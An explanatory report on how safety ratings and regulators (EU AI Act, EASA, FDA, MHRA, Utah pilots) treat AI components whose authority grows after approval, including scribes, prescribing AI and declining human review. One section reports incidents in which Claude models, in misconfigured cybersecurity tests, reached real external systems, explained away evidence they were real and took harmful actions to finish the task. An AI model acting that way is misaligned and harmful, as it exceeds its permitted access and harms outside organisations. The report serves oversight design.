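An organization that changes an AI system's purpose can become its provider. If an ambulance service buys a general office assistant and sets it up to rank emergency calls, the service takes on the provider's duties for the resulting high-risk system. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*, adds that a company can take on these duties by substantially modifying a system or selling it under its own name.

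This puts the duties on the party that knows the new use, but that party may know little about the model. The amended Act therefore requires the original provider to hand over technical documentation, explain known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. The provider is exempt if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one, so a single sentence in the terms of use could leave the ambulance service with all the duties and little of the evidence. Suppliers of general-purpose models must separately inform companies that build on them about the model's abilities and limits, but this information need not cover emergency calls.

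None of the high-risk duties applies yet. The European Parliament's summary and Mills give these dates:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, and the AI Office's power to enforce the duties for general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for listed uses, such as sorting emergency calls |
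| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as infusion pumps |

The amendments postponed the last two dates by 16 and 12 months, partly because the technical standards were late. By October 2026, Europe's standards bodies had published only one of them, on quality management. The Commission had not yet asked for any standards on general-purpose models. It points to the code of practice instead. Unlike a harmonised standard, the code doesn't give providers who follow it a legal presumption of compliance.

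### Regulators and language models in 2026

According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, EASA's Proposed Issue 03 would cover aviation AI that does specific jobs in defined contexts, explicitly including today's language models. It would exclude a hypothetical AI that can do anything, because nobody can certify one at present. A general-purpose language model can fit within these limits if the applicant gives it one defined job, which amounts to assigning the criticality level to the job rather than to the model.

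The blog post also reports that the draft would accept off-the-shelf models after careful evaluation of their performance and under strict limits on criticality, which the post doesn't specify. In its own announcement, EASA lists reinforcement learning and symbolic AI as techniques the draft adds, but doesn't mention language models. EASA's current ceiling is level C for supervised learning and level D for unsupervised learning. It isn't clear which level applies to language models, because suppliers train them in several stages that don't all fit one category.

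These limits are far from binding. Ryan reports that in September 2026 EASA had not yet responded to comments on its first proposed rules, NPA 2025-07. Developers already describe their products by role. Kairós Aeroespacial, another finalist in EASA's competition, has built a cockpit system that helps crews compare options and notice uncertainty, and stresses that the pilot makes the decision. Whether the pilot's role justifies a lower criticality level depends on how much time and information the pilot has to disagree with the system.

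In medicine, the FDA regulates products by their intended use. A general-purpose chatbot is usually not a medical device, even if doctors ask it about insulin, but a product that uses the same model to recommend insulin rates generally is. In 2024 the agency asked its digital health advisory committee how to evaluate devices that use generative AI, such as language models. RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI* (2026) reports that officials from the FDA and the MHRA, its UK counterpart, discussed frameworks better suited to such products at a Boston conference in October 2026. Both agencies were still developing the frameworks.

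The MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026) makes recommendations for a future British framework, but they are not yet rules. Its chairs, a hospital doctor and a general practitioner, report that patients want human oversight and clear accountability. One chapter of the recommendations covers responsibility across the health system. Another covers regulation over a product's whole life, which matters for a language model because a hospital can start using it for a new task long after approval.

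## When a component's role and authority grow after approval

A manufacturer rates a component for the job it has at the time, but that job can grow afterwards. A clinical scribe, for example, is software that listens to a consultation and drafts the notes. Its supplier may replace its language model with a more capable one. The hospital may give it more permissions or tools, such as access to the system that orders tests. Or the clinicians may stop checking its drafts.

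In the formula behind the medical software classes, a new version changes the chance that the software fails, and less checking raises the chance that the safeguards fail. Giving the scribe more authority can make safeguard failures more likely, because it may act before anyone checks its work, and can make harm more likely, because its mistakes may do more damage.

Improving a model can also weaken the human review that catches its mistakes. Suppose the old model makes a mistake in 5% of notes and clinicians catch 90% of the mistakes, so 5 in every 1,000 notes stay wrong. The new model makes a mistake in only 1% of notes. Clinicians rarely see one, so they start to skim and catch only 40%. Now 6 in every 1,000 notes stay wrong, even though the new model makes a fifth as many mistakes.

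A supplier knows when it replaces a model, though a hospital may not notice if the model runs on the supplier's servers. New permissions appear in a settings file or an access log. But no code, setting or document changes when clinicians begin to skim the model's output.

### Which changes lead to a new rating

If engineers repeated their analysis after each change, the four main schemes would give these results:

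| Scheme | More capable version, same job | More permissions or tools | Less checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAL | Same level | Higher if a failure becomes more severe | Higher if the severity class relied on pilots catching errors |
| ASIL | Same level | Higher if severity, exposure or controllability gets worse | Higher in principle, but ISO 26262 assumes that drivers obey the law |
| IEC 62304 | Same class | Higher if the remaining risk becomes unacceptable | Higher if the remaining risk becomes unacceptable |
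| MIL-STD-882E | Same index | Higher if the control category changes, unless the index is already 1 | Unclear, because the operator formally keeps the same role |

The schemes assign levels by the job a component does, so a more capable version doing the same job keeps its level. Its developers must still show that it meets that level's requirements. The one exception is when a weak barrier, such as an ordinary password, kept the old model away from dangerous equipment. A new model that is better at breaking into systems may then need a higher level.

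The schemes can therefore deal with most growth if someone repeats the analysis, which a design change normally triggers. Under DO-178C, developers who modify approved software return to the system's safety assessment, and they can follow a set procedure to raise old software to a higher level. ISO 26262 requires an analysis when a car maker modifies a system or uses it in a different environment. Under IEC 62304, manufacturers must check whether a change could cause new hazardous situations. MIL-STD-882E requires programmes to track hazards throughout a system's life, and a contract can also require safety engineers to review proposed design changes.

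When people check a component's output less, its design stays the same, so the change may go unnoticed until someone reports an incident. A review after a design change can still reach the wrong answer, as Boeing's did when it left MCAS classified as "major" after quadrupling its authority. The EU's AI Act also covers changes of purpose, but it moves legal duties to whoever made the change and does not set a criticality level.

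### Impact analysis of a retrained model

Developers usually control changes with an impact analysis, in which they work out what a change could affect and which work to repeat. Suppose the developers of the insulin pump rewrite the routine that converts units. They trace the routine to its requirements, find every other part that uses its result, and rerun the tests that cover those parts. They also check whether the hazard analysis still holds. If the routine is 200 lines of a 20,000-line program, most of the old evidence remains valid.

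This saves much less work with a learned component. Retraining can change every parameter in a network, so the developers can't identify a part that stayed the same, and they have to repeat all the tests of the model's behaviour.

The new model can be better on average and still do worse in some cases. Suppose the old model got 20 of 1,000 test orders wrong and the new one got 10 wrong, but six of those 10 were orders the old model got right. If one of the six is a tenfold overdose and the old model's mistakes were mostly spelling errors, the new model is more dangerous. The developers need to compare the two models case by case, as well as by total errors.

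### Changes approved in advance

Medical regulators have created a way to approve updates in advance. In a predetermined change control plan, a manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and what risks they bring. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission.

The company with the head scan triage tool could, for example, plan to retrain its network on images from new scanners and release an update only if it misses no more than 5% of bleeds in a fixed set of tests. The fixed limit is important because a plan that allowed each version to miss one percentage point more than the last could take the miss rate from 5% to 10% in five updates.

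Predetermined change control plans generally can't cover a larger role. According to Medmarc's *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans*, a summary by an insurer of medical companies, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum assumes in its 2026 guidance that the planned changes won't alter the original intended use. The FDA takes a similar position, with narrow exceptions. The maker of a class II device may be able to add use with another device or a test for another genetic variant. A plan for a class III device can name a subgroup of the patients the approval already covers.

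The triage company could therefore use a plan to retrain its network, but not to let the network clear scans as normal without a radiologist. This limit is sensible because the tool's class depends on the radiologist. But the plan doesn't cover radiologists becoming less careful, since that changes neither the product nor its intended use.

EASA's draft rules do not allow a system to keep learning during certified operations, the agency explains in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article in the aviation training press. Developers must train the model offline and introduce each update through a controlled, documented process. Operators also have to monitor the system in service for errors and new risks.

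The main reason for this ban is that test evidence applies only to the model that was tested. A fleet of 100 aircraft can demonstrate the rate for a major failure in ten months, but only if they all carry the same model. If the runway detector on each aircraft learned from its own flights, the fleet would soon have 100 different detectors. A single aircraft would need 82 years to fly as many hours, and its detector could not learn during that time.

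The ban delays corrections. If the detector fails at an airport with unusual runway lights, it will make the same mistake there until the developers release an update. But once tests show that an offline update doesn't cause new errors elsewhere, it can correct all 100 aircraft at once.

### A scribe that takes on more work

The British regulator, the MHRA, has published examples of how a product's status changes as its role grows. Its *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026) describes nine versions of software that turns speech into clinical documents, many of them based on large language models. Five are not medical devices, including a scribe that only transcribes a consultation and one that summarises it for a clinician to review. A version that suggests diagnoses is a medical device, and so is one that decides which tests a patient needs and orders them without a clinician's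 confirmation.

The guidance covers the regulatory class of the whole product (I, IIa, IIb or III in Britain) but not the IEC 62304 class of its software, so the figures here are assumptions. Suppose the manufacturer accepts a risk of death or serious injury of up to one in 1,000 for each faulty output. The calculation assumes the faulty output will occur, as IEC 62304 requires.

| What the scribe does | Device under the MHRA's guidance? | Errors that clinicians miss | Missed errors that cause serious harm | Risk | IEC 62304 class |
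|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcribes | No | 5% | 1 in 100 | 1 in 2,000 | A |
| Summarises | No | 8% | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,250 | A |
| Suggests diagnoses | Yes, probably class IIa | 30% | 1 in 50 | 1 in 167 | C |
| Chooses and orders tests | Yes, probably at least class IIa | 100% | 1 in 50 | 1 in 50 | C |

The first two classes are hypothetical, because the current edition of IEC 62304 applies only to medical devices.

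The software moves from class A to class C when it starts to suggest diagnoses, even though a clinician still makes every decision, because clinicians miss more errors in diagnoses than in summaries. They were in the room, so they can check a summary against what they remember, but they have nothing similar to check a diagnosis against. Moving from suggesting to ordering increases the software's authority much more, but its class stays the same because C is already the highest.

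The product's regulatory class may not change at that step either, because the rules have no criterion for whether a person approves the software's actions. Software that allows "direct diagnosis", which includes supplying decisive information for a diagnosis, belongs in class IIa, and an outside body must certify it. The MHRA gives no class for the scribe that orders tests, but its reasoning about decisive information suggests at least IIa. Class IIb is mainly for software that monitors vital functions where a sudden change could endanger the patient.

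Suppose that clinicians grow used to good summaries and miss 50% of the errors instead of 8%. The risk would rise to 0.5 × 0.01, or one in 200, which would put the summarising scribe in class C. Its status under the guidance would not change. The MHRA tells manufacturers to reconsider, every time the product changes, whether the device rules apply. It also tells them to reduce the risk of foreseeable misuse through design before they resort to warnings. But it states that misuse alone doesn't normally give a product a new intended purpose.

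A manufacturer's claims can change a tool's regulatory status without any change to the software. In one of the examples, the summarising scribe becomes a medical device because its manufacturer advertises that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning". The Royal College of Physicians objects that regulators could treat similar tools differently because of how companies market them, regardless of how they work in practice. According to BMJ Group's *AI scribes*, critics also complain that the guidance leaves doctors to judge the accuracy of products they aren't trained to assess.

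Judging a product by its intended purpose is practical because a regulator can read the manufacturer's claims before the product goes on sale, when nobody knows yet how clinicians will use it. The guidance also prevents the most obvious evasion, since a general disclaimer such as "not for diagnosis" doesn't count if the sales material implies otherwise. But the RCP's criticism is justified for products already in use, because by then it is possible to measure how many errors clinicians catch, and a status based on the manufacturer's claims doesn't reflect the result.

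### How much autonomy users give AI agents

There is little published data on how clinicians' checking changes over months of using a scribe. The best measurements of growing authority come from programming. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers millions of interactions with the company's Claude models, many through Claude Code, an agent that edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer.

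By default, the user of Claude Code has to approve each action. Users can also turn on automatic approval. Those with fewer than 50 sessions did so for everything in about 20% of their sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is one stretch of work between the user's instruction and the agent's next stop.)

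Anthropic concludes that experienced users still exercise oversight, but by watching and stepping in rather than approving each step. This is plausible, and this kind of oversight may work well for code, because a programmer can usually restore the previous version. For an AI scribe that orders drugs, it would be a weaker safeguard than approving each order first, because a mistaken order could reach the pharmacy before anyone notices.

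Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest 0.1% of turns went from under 25 minutes to over 45. They lengthened steadily and did not jump when a new model came out, which suggests that the growth came partly from users giving existing models more to do. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, while the number of users doubled. A typical turn lasted about 45 seconds throughout.

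When using agents Anthropic's customers built, people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. One likely reason is that approving every step becomes impractical when a task has hundreds of them.

These figures come from one company, and Claude classified many of the interactions. People who reach 750 sessions may also have been more trusting from the start than those who gave up after ten, so the comparison may overstate how much any one person changes. The findings about programmers may also not apply to nurses or pilots. But the data show that a tool can have twice as much authority with one group of users as with another, without any new approval from its manufacturer.

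### Access that nobody meant to grant

A component can also gain authority by accident. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. All four happened during cybersecurity tests, in which a model tries to break into a practice target. According to their instructions, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the test environments connected. The models also ran without the usual safeguards against cybersecurity misuse, as is standard in such tests.

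Under the rating schemes, the isolated test network was an external safeguard. With it in place, a model could at worst have damaged a practice machine, so a low criticality level would have been reasonable. One wrong setting removed the safeguard and made that level far too low. Nobody had decided to give the models more access, so nothing would have triggered a change review.

The error also took a long time to find. Anthropic disclosed three of the incidents in July 2026 and discovered the fourth, which dated from January, in August. It then searched about 481 million records of its models' work and found no others as severe.

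Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents, but it describes isolation as only one of several necessary layers of defence. It also faulted the models, which tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real and took harmful actions to finish their task. In a simulated version of the most serious incident, the model involved took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The newer models were safer in this respect, but a safeguard that fails three times in ten would justify hardly any reduction in criticality level. The difference also shows why developers have to test each new version, even if its job stays the same.

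### Planned growth in Utah

A component's authority can grow by design, not only through accident or gradual change. In October 2026 the state of Utah began a pilot in which software from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments, with physicians reviewing less as the number of patients rises. According to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, patients upload photographs of their face and answer health questions, the AI recommends a treatment, and the patients check in every week. The AI may prescribe only treatments applied to the skin, and anything else goes to a clinician.

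There are three stages, according to Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out. Up to the 500th patient, a physician reviews each one afterwards. From then on, physicians check only a weekly sample. (Nolla's chief medical adviser told KSL that the second stage covers about 500 further patients, which would end it nearer the 600th.)

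The legal basis is the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's 12-month *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026). It relaxes the state's rules only for the service Nolla described in its proposal, and it makes clear that Utah does not endorse the technology. Even if the acne treatments went well, the company could not start prescribing other kinds of drugs under the same agreement.

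This is much better than unplanned growth. The state knows in advance when the AI will gain authority, the company sends monthly reports, and the treatments limit how much harm a mistake can do. But the stages, as KSL and Bruce describe them, depend on the number of patients, not on an error rate, and 100 patients is a small sample. If physicians find no mistakes among them, they can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below 3%. At a rate of 3%, 12 of the next 400 patients would receive a wrong prescription before a physician looked at it.

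The weekly sample would catch mistakes slowly. Suppose the AI writes 200 prescriptions a week, 1% of them are wrong, and a physician checks ten. On average, the physician would find the first mistake after ten weeks. By then, about 20 patients would have received a wrong prescription. Nolla also tested the system on more than 10,000 cases beforehand. If those cases resemble the patients who sign up, they provide far more evidence than the first stage can.

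Other pilots in Utah follow the same pattern. The Utah Department of Commerce describes one with Legion Health, whose AI can renew existing prescriptions but not start new ones or change a dose. Clinicians review the first 250 requests beforehand and the next 1,000 afterwards, then a random sample each month. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the state approved three new pilots in October that could eventually provide medications and care plans without human review.

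Results from an earlier pilot suggest that the number of patients is a poor reason to reduce review. Doctronic's AI also handles renewals, and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company's physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals the AI recommended during the first five months. The sample was small and not every disagreement is a dangerous error, but the state would want to understand the disagreements before the AI renews prescriptions by itself. The Utah Medical Board (2026) objected to this pilot because each renewal requires a clinician to reassess the patient, and because nobody had consulted the board. A state official told KSL that members of the medical licensing board were involved in the Nolla pilot.

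Utah may soon put such steps into law. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) summarises a draft from November that divides clinical AI into three classes. An assistive system takes no clinical action until a licensed provider decides. A directive system follows a protocol approved in advance, and a provider reviews its actions only afterwards. An integrated autonomous system makes diagnoses, gives treatment or writes prescriptions with no meaningful review. A review is meaningful only if a provider evaluates "the specific output for the specific individual" before the patient receives it. Nolla's AI would probably begin as assistive and become directive at the 101st patient. Once physicians check only a sample, it looks much more like an autonomous system. Each change of class would be a natural time to rate the AI again.

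### Rating for the widest foreseeable role

One remedy is to give a component the level it would need in the largest role it could reasonably acquire. If the scribe's manufacturer expects to add diagnoses within two years, it can develop the software to class C from the beginning. It then doesn't have to reconstruct a detailed design and unit tests for a product already in hundreds of hospitals. EASA similarly bases its AI levels on the most a system can do.

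The objection is that a language model has no obvious widest role. A hospital could connect a scribe's model to a ventilator, so every scribe would need the highest criticality level, even those that only produce transcripts. Manufacturers couldn't meet that level's requirements, and hospitals might turn to ordinary chatbots that nobody has rated.

A narrower version of the rule avoids this. The manufacturer could rate the product for the roles it plans or advertises, and for those the product's existing permissions allow. A scribe whose account can place orders would be class C even if the ordering feature is switched off, while a scribe that can only save a draft would not. This is reasonable for growth that the manufacturer controls, but it works less well when a hospital connects the product to something the manufacturer never considered.

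### Rating for limits enforced outside the model

The manufacturer can also rate the component for what other parts of the system allow it to do. Suppose the hospital's ordering system rejects any order without a clinician's electronic signature, and the scribe cannot create that signature. The supplier can then replace the scribe's model without changing the rating, because the new model can't place an order by itself, however capable it is. The signature check has to be developed to the criticality level that matches the harm it prevents, but it is a short program that engineers can test thoroughly.

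Anthropic's incidents are the best argument against relying on limits outside the model. The isolation of the test environments was one such limit, and it failed because of one wrong setting. Limits on actions also don't stop the scribe from leaving a penicillin allergy out of a summary it has permission to write. The signature is no safeguard if clinicians sign without reading the summary.

The first problem is fairly easy to solve, because a program can test a limit by trying to break it. Every night, the program could use the scribe's account to place an unsigned order for a fictitious patient and raise an alarm if the order goes through. A wrong setting would then go unnoticed for a day at most, whereas the January incident took months to discover. The other two problems remain. Outside limits control what a component can do directly, so they are a good basis for rating authority but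 not for rating the effect of bad information on people.

### Re-rating at set triggers

The last option is to decide in advance which events require a new analysis. A new model version would trigger a full set of tests. A new permission or tool would trigger a new rating, as would evidence that people are catching fewer errors than expected when the component was rated.

This approach depends on someone noticing the event that should trigger a new analysis. Suppliers may update a model every few weeks, and a company that has to repeat its analysis each time has a reason to call most updates minor. A decline in human checking is even harder to detect, because it happens gradually and the manufacturer isn't there to see it.

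But a hospital can measure how well clinicians check the scribe's work. Airports test their X-ray screeners by inserting pictures of weapons into the images of real bags. Similarly, a hospital could plant 100 known errors a month in the scribe's draft summaries and remove any that the clinicians miss before the software saves the note. The class A rating assumed that clinicians miss 8% of errors. Suppose the hospital reviews the rating whenever they miss 15 or more of the 100. If the true miss rate is still 8%, this would cause a false alarm in about one month in 75. If the miss rate has risen to 20%, the test would have about a 92% chance of detecting the change in the first month.

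Planted errors would take up clinicians' time, and clinicians who know about the test might read more carefully, which a hospital would probably welcome. The harder problem is that the hospital would have the results while the manufacturer is responsible for the class, so their contract would have to require the hospital to share the figures. Utah already gets similar information in monthly reports, which an official told KSL cover the number of patients and any outcomes the company has observed. To show whether the physicians' review still works, the reports would also need to include how many of the AI's mistakes the physicians caught.
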